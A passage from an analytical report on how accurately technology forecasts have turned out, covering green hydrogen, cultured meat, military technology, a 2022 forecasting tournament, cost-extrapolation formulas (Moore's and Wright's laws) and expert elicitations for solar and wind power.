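Meanwhile, the distant forecasts rose, with the capacity that companies planned to have by 2030 going from 161 GW in 2021 to 422 GW in 2023. These forecasts are unlikely to prove too low, though the horizon version of Amara's law implies they could. Electrolyser capacity doubled in 2025 to a little over 4 GW, according to the IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* (2026). Ueckerdt puts growth over the past five years at more than 50% a year. At 50% a year, 4 GW would become about 30 GW by 2030, and reaching 422 GW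 would take growth of about 150% a year.

The 2030 plans have started to shrink. By mid-2026 the IEA had cut its estimate of how much clean hydrogen projects might produce in 2030 by 10 million tonnes, to 27 million. This includes hydrogen made from fossil fuels with carbon capture. Companies had firmly committed to 4.3 million of the 27 million tonnes. The world made almost 1 million tonnes of clean hydrogen in 2025.

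Growth of 50% a year is fast by most standards and could be the start of an S-curve. A forecaster who extrapolated it in 2021 might have done well. The companies announcing projects were badly wrong because they expected far more. They had an incentive to be optimistic, since announcing a plant costs little and can attract subsidies and customers. The rate of 7% therefore measures the reliability of company plans. Independent experts may have been more careful, which the 2022 tournament described below lets us check.

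Odenweller and Ueckerdt also suggest why green hydrogen has not taken off as solar did. Solar panels are small, identical and factory-made, and projects built from them rarely face the delays common in large custom-built plants. An electrolyser's core is also mass-produced, but the rest of a hydrogen plant is complicated and must be tailored to its site. Many projects also have no customer who has agreed to take the hydrogen, and a steelworks that converts to it may be stuck with an expensive fuel.

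### Cultured meat

Cultured meat comes from animal cells grown in a tank. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (2021) collected 273 public predictions about it, mostly from cultured meat companies and a few researchers. By the time of an update in January 2022, 90 predictions about when the meat would be on the market had come due. Ten were right, and the other 80 were too early.

| Prediction | Made in | Outcome |
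|---|---|---|
| Processed meat attainable in five years, with funding (Paul Kosnik, scientist) | 2006 | Not by 2011 |
| Could be commercialised within ten years (Jason Matheny, New Harvest) | 2009 | First sale in December 2020 |
| On shelves by the end of the year (the company Just) | 2018 | First sale in December 2020 |
| In high-end restaurants by 2019, at $3 to $4 a pound by 2021 (Memphis Meats) | 2018 | Neither happened on time |

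The first sale was of chicken nuggets, about 70% cultured, at a private members' club in Singapore. The company sold them at a loss, and the club soon took them off the menu because of production delays.

Even among the original nine successes, three count as correct only because the forecaster said a product was "at least" some number of years away, and another was Eat Just announcing that it would sell its nugget that same week. Almost nobody correctly predicted sales more than seven years ahead. The sample wasn't systematic, many predictions were vague, and the pandemic may have delayed some products due in 2020 or 2021.

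Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies long-term futures, responded that such collections probably miss the pessimists, partly because people who expect a long wait are reluctant to name a year. He called the record a case of Amara's law, in which forecasters had made "a rate mistake, but perhaps not an eventual outcome mistake". He may be right, but so far only the first half of the law, short-term overestimation, has happened, and the record would look the same if cultured meat never became more than a curiosity.

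Forecasts for cultured meat may show how a switch to underestimation could begin. In 2022 the research group Rethink Priorities paid forecasters to estimate how much cultured meat the world would produce by mid-century. Their estimates, published in *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050*, were much less optimistic than the companies had been. Two outside evaluators later argued that the estimates were too low. According to *Rethinking the future of cultured meat*, they blamed a small group of forecasters who never discussed their answers, a mistake over units, and a way of averaging that pulled the estimates down. They also thought that developments since 2022 justified more optimism. If they are right, forecasts went from too high to too low within a few years. But the forecasts run to 2051, so for now this is a disagreement between two groups of experts.

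### Counting hits across many technologies

A better way around the selection problem is to score every item on a list of forecasts written in advance, including those about technologies now forgotten. Few people have done this for long-range forecasts. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, did it for military technology and summarised the earlier attempts.

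| Study | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright (2002) | Many fields, made in 1967 for 2000 | Judged to have come true | About 80% in computing and communications, below about 50% in every other field |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) | 18 possible developments in mental health care, made in 1981 for 2011 | Happened, or didn't, as forecast | 72% |
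| Fye and colleagues (2013) | Forecasts that gave a year for an event | Happened close to that year | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti (2018) | 81 military technologies, made in the 1990s, mostly for 2020 | A working system existed somewhere | 76% |

Kott and Perconti took their forecasts from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, an army project and a novel about a future war. Ten senior army scientists with doctorates graded the forecasts in their own fields. A forecast counted as correct if, by 2020, a finished system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in at least experimental use in any country. Partly correct forecasts could earn partial credit.

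The 76% isn't directly comparable with the 14% in Fye and colleagues' study because the two studies used different rules for counting a forecast as correct. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast horizon, so a forecast made in 1995 for 2015 would pass if the event happened between 2009 and 2021. It would fail if the technology arrived in 2003, whereas Kott and Perconti's rule would count a forecast as correct even if the system arrived decades early. Experts may be fairly good at predicting which technologies will exist in 25 years but poor at predicting when they will arrive.

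That rule also makes the 76% a poor test of Amara's law. When a forecast such as "X will be available by 2020" is wrong, it is always an overestimate. The rule misses underestimates because it marks a forecast as correct even if the technology came much sooner than expected, and it can't count technologies that nobody listed. Kott and Perconti acknowledge the problem of unlisted technologies and call for research on them. A few of their statements predicted that something would not be available, such as laser weapons on ground or air vehicles. Parente and Anderson-Parente's list was better balanced, with nine developments that forecasters expected and nine that they did not, but it was small and covered a single field.

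The score may also be generous, because Kott and Perconti dropped vague statements, worked at the army laboratory that would use such forecasts, and wrote two years before the target date. They rewrote hedged statements, such as that a technology might be possible if research went well, as plain predictions, which could make the forecasters look either better or worse. The score also counted a working prototype as success, which is a much lower bar than wide use and one that cultured meat has met.

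The most consistent result is the difference between fields. Forecasts about sensors, communications, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles. Sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and weapons aimed at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50. Kott and Perconti estimate that a gap this large would be unlikely by chance, and it matches Albright's result for the forecasts of 1967. Albright's explanation was that forecasters could extend the steady improvement already visible in computing and communications in 1967, but had no comparable trend to extend in most other fields.

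If so, the studies suggest that in fields without a measured trend, experts tend to expect things that don't arrive, and can keep doing so for decades. The technology doesn't have to be new. Guns and armoured vehicles were already old in the 1990s, yet forecasts about them were less accurate than those about sensors.

### The 2022 tournament

The best comparison of errors across fields comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on particular risks, forecast 172 questions, mostly about threats to humanity. Unlike companies that announce hydrogen plants, they had incentives to be accurate. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known.

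The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasts were too low for AI and too high for climate technology. It wrote the questions before anyone knew the answers, so the sample isn't biased towards technologies that succeeded, as a historian's might be. One AI question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top maths competition for school pupils, which it did in July 2025. Three others were about scores on MATH, MMLU (a test of knowledge in many academic subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts).

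| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the Olympiad result | 2.3% | 8.6% | It happened |
| Chance of the MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% | It happened |
| Chance of the MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% | It happened |
| Chance of the QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% | It happened |
| Cost of green hydrogen in 2024, per kg (median) | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured from the air in 2024, million tonnes (median) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

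Direct air capture, in the last row, uses machines to remove carbon dioxide from ordinary air. The superforecasters expected 32 times as much of it as there was, and the experts expected 60 times as much. So the companies selling green hydrogen and similar technologies were not the only ones who were optimistic about them.

The superforecasters forecast both fields in the same months, for dates about two or three years away, and were far too cautious about one and far too hopeful about the other. A general tendency to expect too much or too little can't explain this, because it would have pushed both errors the same way. Nor can the horizon version of Amara's law, because the horizons were about the same. Something about the technologies, or about what people knew of them, must have mattered.

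The maturity version fits better, since language models were taking off in 2022 and air capture had barely started. But that judgment relies on hindsight. If language models had stalled in 2023, we would probably describe them as an immature technology that people had hyped, and the forecasts of Olympiad gold might look sensible. Another difference is that the AI questions were about what a system could do in a test, while the climate technology questions were about prices and quantities, which depend on electricity costs, interest rates and whether anyone will pay. The same contrast between capability and use appeared in digital music and genomic medicine.

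The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on all six questions, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about hydrogen and air capture. Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Tichy's self-rated top experts were also relatively optimistic, but unlike in that study, the outcomes here are known.

Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median forecast may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Both types of participant did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

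The institute explains that many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. It is hard to beat a rule that predicts nothing unusual on such questions. The rules' good average therefore doesn't show that they would work during a take-off, which a no-change rule is bound to miss.

The tournament has too few questions to settle much about Amara's law. The four AI results are hardly independent, because a single advance in language models could raise all the test scores and probably helped with the Olympiad too. The two climate questions may also share a cause, such as the rise in interest rates. The opposite errors could then come from as few as two surprises, one in each field. If a coin toss decided the direction of error in each field, the two fields would err in opposite directions half the time.

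The questions also can't show a switch from overoptimism to underestimation, because each field has forecasts made in only one year and, so far, results for only short horizons. The participants also answered questions about 2030, including the cost of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines will remove from the air. If those forecasts underestimate progress after the ones for 2024 overestimated it, the horizon claim will have a real example to support it. For AI, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that human-level AI exists, and experts gave a 9% chance.

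## How well does extrapolating the trend hold up?

In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast did not beat a rule that continued the current trend, though that result is weak evidence about a technology that is taking off. Researchers have tested extrapolation much more thoroughly on costs, using old price records for products from transistors to beer. Extrapolated costs are often fairly accurate, and a forecaster can estimate the likely size of the error in advance. But the method needs a record of past costs, which a new technology doesn't have, and it works much less well for predicting deployment.

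### Two formulas

In its general form, Moore's law makes cost depend only on time:

C(*t*) = C₀ · e^(μ*t*)

C(*t*) is the cost of one unit in year *t*, adjusted for inflation, and C₀ is the cost in year 0. The number e is about 2.718, and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative if the cost is falling. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by 9.5% a year.

Wright's law makes cost depend on production:

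C = *a* · X^*b*

X is cumulative production, the number of units all producers have made so far. The cost of the first unit is *a*, and the exponent *b* is negative if costs fall with experience. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^*b*, so the learning rate is 1 − 2^*b*.

Suppose a product costs $100 when factories have made 1,000 of them and $50 when they have made 10,000. Then *b* is ln(0.5) / ln(10), or −0.30. Since 2^(−0.30) is 0.81, the learning rate is 19%.

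The same record also fits Moore's law if cumulative production has grown at a steady rate. If it grows by 30% a year, *r* = ln(1.3) = 0.26. Substituting this growth into Wright's law gives Moore's law with μ = *b* · *r* = −0.079, so costs fall by 7.6% a year. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found that cumulative production grows this smoothly for many products, which makes it hard to tell from the data which law is right.

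The laws give different forecasts once growth slows. If cumulative production in the example grows by only 10% a year from now on, Moore's law still predicts that the cost will fall from $50 to $23 in ten years, but Wright's law predicts a fall only to $38.

The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law also matters for policy. If Wright's law describes a cause, subsidising a technology makes it cheaper, whereas under Moore's law costs fall at the same rate whatever governments do. A good fit doesn't show which law is right, because lower prices also lead people to buy more, which raises production. One way round this is to study a period when something other than price drove production, such as the Second World War. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* cites a study of that period, which found that stimulating demand did lower prices, but also that a steady exponential trend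 predicted costs about as well as Wright's law.

### Testing the formulas on old data

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 products, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy technologies. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data available by some past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened later.

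| Formula | Cost depends on | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best |
| Wright, one year late | Cumulative production a year earlier | Similar |
| Moore | Time | Close behind, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large, erratic errors |

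The two-variable formulas did worst. Nordhaus's formula fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. With only 10 to 39 years of data per product, an extra variable mostly helps a formula fit noise.

The hindcasts gave Wright's law an advantage. It predicts cost from cumulative production, and the hindcasts used the actual production figures. Real forecasters would have to predict production too, and their errors would add to the error in cost. Moore's law was nearly as accurate without production data, so it is probably the better choice for forecasting a product's cost in a given year if present trends continue.

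The choice of formula matters much less than the product being forecast. Differences between products were about ten times as large as differences between formulas. Beer, sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

### The solar forecast for 2020

Nagy and colleagues also used Moore's law and data from 1977 to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from solar panels on homes. They forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. These ranges reflect the typical forecast error, so an outcome slightly outside them would not be very surprising.

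The closest available outcome is for 2022, when *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* reports an average of 9.7 cents across countries. On the path from 6 cents in 2020 to 2 cents in 2030, the forecast for 2022 would be 4.8 cents. By this measure, the forecast overestimated progress by a factor of two, about the error the researchers had estimated for 2020.

The comparison is rough. The average gives every country the same weight, so small, expensive markets count as much as China, which probably makes solar look more expensive than it was for most buyers. But the actual figure covers all solar power, while the forecast was for panels on homes, which produce more expensive electricity. Nagy and colleagues put the cost of electricity from large plants at about two-thirds of that from homes, which would lower their forecast for 2022 to 3.2 cents. The forecast was probably too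 optimistic, but we can't say by how much.

Extrapolating the trend still did better than the main alternative. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar plants would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from integrated assessment models, which model the economy, energy and climate together and inform Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year.

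If a solar plant cost $100 in 2010, the average model projection would have put the cost at $77 in 2020, and none would have put it below $54. Panel prices had fallen by roughly 10% a year since 1980, and extending that trend would have given $35. The actual cost was $20, so the trend also underestimated progress, but by much less than the models did.

Nagy and colleagues overestimated progress even though costs fell faster than the trend that decade. This is probably because they forecast from the long-run trend line, which was well below the latest price. Solar prices had risen in the 2000s because materials became expensive, so costs had to fall unusually fast just to get back to the line.

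### How wrong should a forecaster expect to be?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from the latest price instead. Their version of Moore's law is a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*)

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, so equal steps in *y* are equal percentage changes in cost. Each year *y* changes by μ, the drift, plus a random shock *n*(*t*), whose typical size is K. The shocks are permanent. If a shortage raises the cost by 10%, the forecast for every later year also rises by 10%, whereas with a fixed trend line we would expect the cost to return to the line.

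To forecast τ years ahead, you take the latest value of *y* and add τ times the average past change. If the record contains *m* yearly changes, the expected squared error is

K² · (τ + τ²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate, and the second from not knowing the true drift, μ. A mistake in μ causes a forecast error that grows in proportion to the horizon, τ, so the squared error grows with τ². When the horizon is as long as the record, the two terms are equal, and beyond that most of the error comes from having too little data to estimate μ accurately.

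For solar panels, K is about 0.15. The table shows the typical error as a factor, so 2.3 means the actual cost will typically be within a factor of 2.3 of the forecast.

| Years ahead | With 5 yearly changes on record | With 33 yearly changes on record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, each using only five yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts but were larger. To match them, the researchers had to assume that about 63% of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change. They chose 63% because it fitted the errors, although the technologies' own records suggested about 25%. With 63%, predicted and actual errors agreed at almost every horizon. That is a good result for a model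 with one adjusted number, but it isn't a test on wholly new data.

The direction of the errors matters more for Amara's law. Up to 11 years ahead, the hindcasts were not reliably too high or too low. At longer horizons, extending cost trends tended to overestimate progress slightly, which is the opposite of what the horizon version of the law predicts.

The tendency to overestimate progress may be stronger than these results suggest, because the sample favours technologies that kept improving. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power. They judged this from the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Way and colleagues write that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Coal, for example, costs about what it did in 1890. Anyone using these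 methods on a young technology is assuming that it belongs to the minority whose costs fall.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels has held up well so far. They started from $0.82 per watt in 2013 and assumed a fall of about 10% a year, which gives $0.30 in 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* reports an actual price of about $0.26 in 2020 dollars, which would be slightly lower in 2013 dollars. With the carry-over included, their formula gives a typical error of a factor of two over ten years, so they were lucky to come this close. The 2023 price was unusually low because of the glut in China.

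### Forecasts for solar, wind and batteries

Way and colleagues tested Wright's law the same way on solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers. They calibrated the model at regular intervals, using only the data available at each point, and gave it the actual production figures for later years. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within the model's 95% range. Forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate because the record was short and prices had been volatile.

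The forecast ranges are very wide. Way and colleagues expect solar electricity to cost between $2 and $40 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if the world moves quickly away from fossil fuels. A forecast that wide would be hard to get wrong. It is mainly useful for showing that solar will very probably be cheap, since even $40 is less than half the 2022 average of $97 across countries.

In November 2026, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* reported that such forecasts had typically stayed within their 95% ranges. This isn't independent confirmation, because the paper cites the 2022 backtests as its evidence and Farmer co-wrote both. Farmer also co-wrote all the other tests described so far, and the tests share much of the same data. Too few years have passed since 2022 to judge forecasts that run to 2050.

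The newer paper does change the forecast for wind. Way and colleagues had treated wind power as a single technology with one learning rate. The newer paper splits the cost into parts and finds that turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, have not fallen in almost three decades. This is likely because bigger turbines are cheaper per unit of power but harder to put up.

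When one part of a technology's cost falls and the rest stays constant, the total falls more slowly over time, and this slowdown can't be seen in advance from the total alone. Suppose wind turbines cost $700 per kilowatt and everything else stays at $700. If turbines get 4% cheaper every year, the total falls by 2% in the first year but by only about 1.2% a year after 20 years. In the new forecast, wind power costs $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and never falls below about $35, while solar reaches about $8.

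The models that did so badly on solar have improved as well. The paper compared its forecasts with about 570 projections for 2040 from 13 integrated assessment models, and 85% of the projected solar costs were above its median forecast. Much of the gap arose because many projections started from too high a current cost for solar. When the researchers corrected for that, most of the projections agreed with the paper's forecasts.

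### Before take-off, there is little to extrapolate

These methods are weakest when a technology is new, which is the period Amara's law begins with. The formula for the expected error assumes you know K, the typical size of the shocks. If you have to estimate K from the same record, the expected squared error is twice as large when the record has five yearly changes and three times as large when it has four. With three, it has no finite value. Nagy and colleagues left out any product with less than ten years of data on both cost and production, so their results don't cover newer products.

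Some technologies have no record to extrapolate. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses Wright's law to estimate how much cheaper parts such as magnets and lasers could become as manufacturers make more of them. But nobody has built a commercial fusion plant, so forecasters have to borrow or assume a learning rate for the plants themselves. Way and colleagues say their method can't be used when data are too sparse, and suggest asking experts instead. Where both are available, they consider experts less reliable than trends.

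Electrolysers, the machines that make green hydrogen, show what can happen when there is some data but not enough. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) looked at proton exchange membrane (PEM) electrolysers, whose core, called the stack, costs about $600 per kilowatt in the West. They asked how much capacity the world would have to build to bring that down to $100 at a learning rate of 20%.

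The capacity needed to reach $100 depends on what counts as experience. If cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative capacity, getting from $600 to $100 takes about eight doublings, or about 260 times the starting capacity. The world had built only 1.1 GW of PEM electrolysers by the end of 2024, so if only those count, reaching $100 takes about 287 GW. But it had also built 22.6 GW of alkaline electrolysers, an older type that the chemical industry has long used. If experience with each type lowers the cost of the other, the starting total is 23.7 GW and reaching $100 takes 6,180 GW.

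Both assumptions are defensible because the two types do the same job, but PEM electrolysers need platinum and iridium and a different manufacturing process. Atouife and Jenkins don't choose between the assumptions, and recommend that forecasters run several versions and check whether their conclusions change.

The learning rate is just as uncertain. For PEM electrolysers alone, the same calculation gives about 80 GW at a learning rate of 25% and about 2,300 GW at 15%. Atouife and Jenkins consider that whole range plausible.

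It is also uncertain whether costs will fall. Nuclear reactors have become more expensive worldwide as utilities have built more of them, although South Korea lowered its costs. The rest of an electrolysis plant, which accounts for most of the cost, could also become more expensive if every site needs its own design. A forecaster who applies the learning rate of solar panels to hydrogen plants assumes that their costs will follow the pattern of solar panels rather than reactors.

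### Breaks and floors

Even a long record can mislead if the trend changes. The clearest example is the faster fall in sequencing costs after 2007. A forecast range based on the preceding six years could have included the cost four years later only if yearly shocks had been more than twice as large as the average yearly fall. Farmer and Lafond accept that trends sometimes break, but argue that breaks are not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts on average, although the forecast for a technology whose trend does break can still be badly wrong.

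Forecasters also struggle to tell at the time whether a break in a trend will last. Industry experts correctly called the rise in solar prices in the 2000s temporary. The same forecast for sequencing would have been wrong so far, because its cost has not returned to its old path.

Forecasters also have to choose how much history to use. A shorter history lets them spot a new trend sooner but makes them more likely to mistake noise for a change of direction. Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors kept shrinking as they used more history, from 4 yearly changes up to 16, which suggests that rates of progress are usually stable. But technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so the trends that matter most are the hardest to extrapolate.

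Many forecasters expect costs to level off, so they build a minimum cost, or floor, into their models. Way and colleagues found that solar costs had repeatedly fallen below the floors in integrated assessment models, and wrote in 2022 that they knew of no evidence for cost floors. The 2026 wind forecast also has a floor, but it is based on measurements of the parts of the cost that had stopped falling, whereas earlier modellers had mostly chosen theirs to keep the models from building solar plants implausibly fast.

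Physical limits can also end a trend. The engineers who foresaw the limit on clock speeds used physics, because they could not have predicted it from earlier price or performance data.

### Costs can keep falling, but percentage growth has to slow

Solar power took off once panels became cheap enough to compete, without any clear change in their cost trend. A forecaster can therefore use a cost trend to estimate when a technology will undercut its rivals. Farmer and Lafond considered a hypothetical rival that cost a third as much as solar panels in 2013 and whose price stayed the same on average. They estimated that the chance of panels being cheaper would pass 50% after 11 years.

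That doesn't show how much people will then buy. Deployment often grows by a steady percentage for a long time. Solar output, for example, rose by an average of 44% a year for 30 years, according to Way and colleagues. But if deployment follows an S-curve, extending its percentage growth eventually gives a forecast that is too high. If solar and wind kept growing at their present rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, according to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, so growth has to slow before then.

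Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar power. It had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades, to 0.22% of the world's energy use, while total energy use had grown by 2.6% a year. If both trends continued, solar would reach 20% of energy use in 2027. They offered this only as a rough comparison with official scenarios, and warned that the same method would have greatly overestimated nuclear power in 1980.

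Extrapolating the trend has greatly overestimated solar power too. World capacity grew about 29% a year, from about 500 GW in 2018 to about 3,000 GW at the start of 2026. Even if the old rate had lasted until 2018, growth of about 29% a year from then on would put solar at only about 6% of energy use by the end of 2025. The same paper's forecast of panel prices, made from the same kind of data, was off by less than a quarter after ten years.

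Way and colleagues avoid the problem by not forecasting deployment. They assume three S-curves, one for a fast move away from fossil fuels, one for a slow move and one for almost none, and forecast costs for each. Anyone who wants a single deployment forecast has to choose a curve and a ceiling. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviews 25 studies that extrapolated technology trends. According to the review, no method is generally accepted as the best, and success depends on choosing a suitable curve, which is difficult before growth has begun to slow.

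Slower growth would eventually affect cost forecasts too, because Moore's law and Wright's law would then give different results. For solar electricity in 2050, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* forecasts about $8 per megawatt-hour with Moore's law and $12 to $15 with Wright's law. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast, and solar would be far cheaper than it is today under both.

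## How do expert surveys and elicitations compare with models?

Where researchers have compared expert forecasts of energy technologies with extrapolation from past costs, extrapolation came closer to the actual costs, and both methods mostly underestimated progress. Forecasters usually turn to experts when they have no record of past costs to extrapolate from. Experts can also consider things that past prices don't show, such as a factory under construction or a subsidy that is about to end.

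### How an elicitation works

An expert elicitation asks specialists for probabilities or ranges instead of a single number. Some questions give a cost and ask for the chance of reaching it, such as the chance that solar panels will cost $1.20 a watt or less by 2030. Others give a probability and ask for the cost. The 10th percentile is a cost so low that the expert sees only a 10% chance of a lower one, and the 90th percentile is a cost so high that the expert sees only a 10% chance of a higher one. The expert considers the actual cost equally likely to fall above or below the 50th percentile, or median.

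An expert's ranges are calibrated if they contain the true value as often as the expert says they will, so ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain it 90% of the time. According to Resources, a magazine about environmental economics, some experts' 90% ranges have less than a 10% chance of containing the answer, while others' are reliable. Organisers can add questions from the same field whose answers they already know or will soon learn, then give more weight to the experts who did well on them.

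Most experts give ranges that are too narrow, so survey organisers try to get wider ones. In one online survey about nuclear power (included in Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini, 2016, *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*), experts gave their 10th and 90th percentiles before their median. They saw a chart of how overconfident scientists had been about measurements of the speed of light, and then had to imagine how the true cost could fall outside their range.

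### Six energy technologies

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, made the first systematic comparison of the two methods. They used elicitations and four models based on Moore's law or Wright's law to forecast 2019 costs from various starting years, at most ten years earlier. According to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a European Commission summary, the comparison covered nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolyser.

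The models' 90% ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The methods underestimated progress for five of the six, with median forecasts above the actual cost. The exception was probably nuclear power, which has become more expensive worldwide as utilities have built more of it.

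The researchers don't conclude that models are better in general, and six technologies are too few to show it. If the two methods were equally good, the models would do better in at least five of six comparisons about 11% of the time, and more often if the technologies' costs tend to move together. Some of the experts' ranges did contain the actual cost. Way builds such models, but Diaz Anadon and Verdolini have worked on elicitations, so the researchers had no obvious reason to favour the models.

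Farmer and Lafond found that cost extrapolations for 53 technologies were not reliably too high or too low over similar horizons. The underestimates in the newer comparison may therefore be specific to the 2010s, when many governments promoted clean energy. Meng and colleagues also suggest this explanation, but experts could have known about these policies and missed their effect too.

The researchers also forecast 2030 costs for ten technologies. The experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. The models' forecasts were lower than the experts' for modular technologies (those made of many small identical units, like solar farms) and higher for less modular ones. Experts seem to expect technologies to improve at more similar rates than they have in the past. If past trends continue, the experts will have been too pessimistic about modular technologies and too optimistic about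 the others.

### What solar experts expected in 2007

Curtright, Morgan and Keith (2008), in *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies*, asked 18 experts about the future price of solar panels. Large buyers were then paying about $3.50 a watt. The researchers initially asked about a price of $0.30 a watt, roughly what solar would need to compete as a major source of low-carbon electricity. The first experts called this "way too low", so the researchers added a second price of $1.20.

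The table compares the experts' answers with a simple extrapolation that starts at $3.50 in 2007 and continues the decline in panel prices since 1980, roughly 10% a year.

| Price per watt | Experts in 2007 | Extrapolated trend | Actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.20 by 2030 | All gave at least a 70% chance, and most were certain | Reached about 2017 | $0.82 in 2013 |
| $0.30 by 2030 | 7 of 18 gave a better-than-even chance | Reached about 2030 | About $0.26 in 2023 |
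| $0.30 by 2050 | 10 of 18 gave a better-than-even chance | Reached about 2030 | About $0.26 in 2023 |

One expert said that "a buck-twenty is easy" but that getting under a dollar would be hard. Six years later, the price was under a dollar. A forecast from the trend was also too cautious, but about as optimistic as those of the more hopeful experts. A trend measured in 2007 might have shown prices falling a little slower than 10% a year, because they had recently stalled.

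Six experts also made detailed forecasts for crystalline silicon panels, the standard type. Their best estimates for 2030 ranged from $0.60 to $2.00 a watt, depending on the expert and the assumed level of government spending. The actual price in 2023 was less than half the lowest estimate. The 2023 glut can't explain most of that gap.

Curtright and colleagues concluded that solar power might struggle to compete with other large-scale, low-carbon electricity for the next 40 years. They doubted that the price of existing panels could fall below a dollar a watt, partly because prices had not fallen as expected over the previous decade, even though capacity had grown nearly tenfold. A silicon shortage could explain this, but they thought the industry might also be learning more slowly as it matured. Their forecast is one of the few dated cases that fit the idea that forecasters become too cautious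 after a disappointment.

### Two surveys of wind experts

*Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2015 survey of 163 wind specialists, who gave low, median and high estimates for the cost of wind power up to 2050. They were asked to set the low estimate so that the actual cost had only a 10% chance of being lower.

By 2019 the cost of electricity had fallen 28–36% in five years for onshore wind and 28–49% for offshore wind. Both costs were below even the experts' typical low estimate. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021), an account by the US government laboratory that led the surveys, puts the learning rate for onshore wind in those years at 35–46%, two to four times the long-run rate. So a forecaster who extended the long-run rate in 2015 would have done no better than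 the median expert.

Experts forecast offshore wind costs better than trend extrapolation. Some studies had found that these costs rose between 2000 and 2014, so extrapolation would probably have forecast a further rise. The experts correctly expected costs to fall, but they greatly underestimated how fast.

The organisers had asked the experts to ignore interest rates and the price of steel, both of which helped to lower costs, but adjusting for these closes only a small part of the gap for onshore wind. The experts may have underestimated how much pressure auctions would put on prices. Turbines also grew faster than they expected. In 2015 they forecast that the typical North American turbine would grow from 1.9 MW in 2014 to 3.25 MW in 2030. The typical US turbine had already reached 2.5 MW in 2019, which is 44% of the forecast growth in 31% of the time.

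The organisers repeated the survey in 2020 with 140 experts. The typical cost forecast for 2050 was 43% lower than in the first survey for onshore wind and 54% lower for offshore turbines fixed to the seabed. The new experts expected about the same percentage fall as the earlier ones, but from a much lower starting cost. The International Energy Agency's solar projections changed in much the same way. For onshore wind, the 2020 forecast implies a learning rate of about 13%, close to the long-run average. It is too early to judge this forecast, but it is not necessarily too cautious, since wind farm costs other than the turbine have not fallen for almost three decades.

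### Forecasts of battery prices

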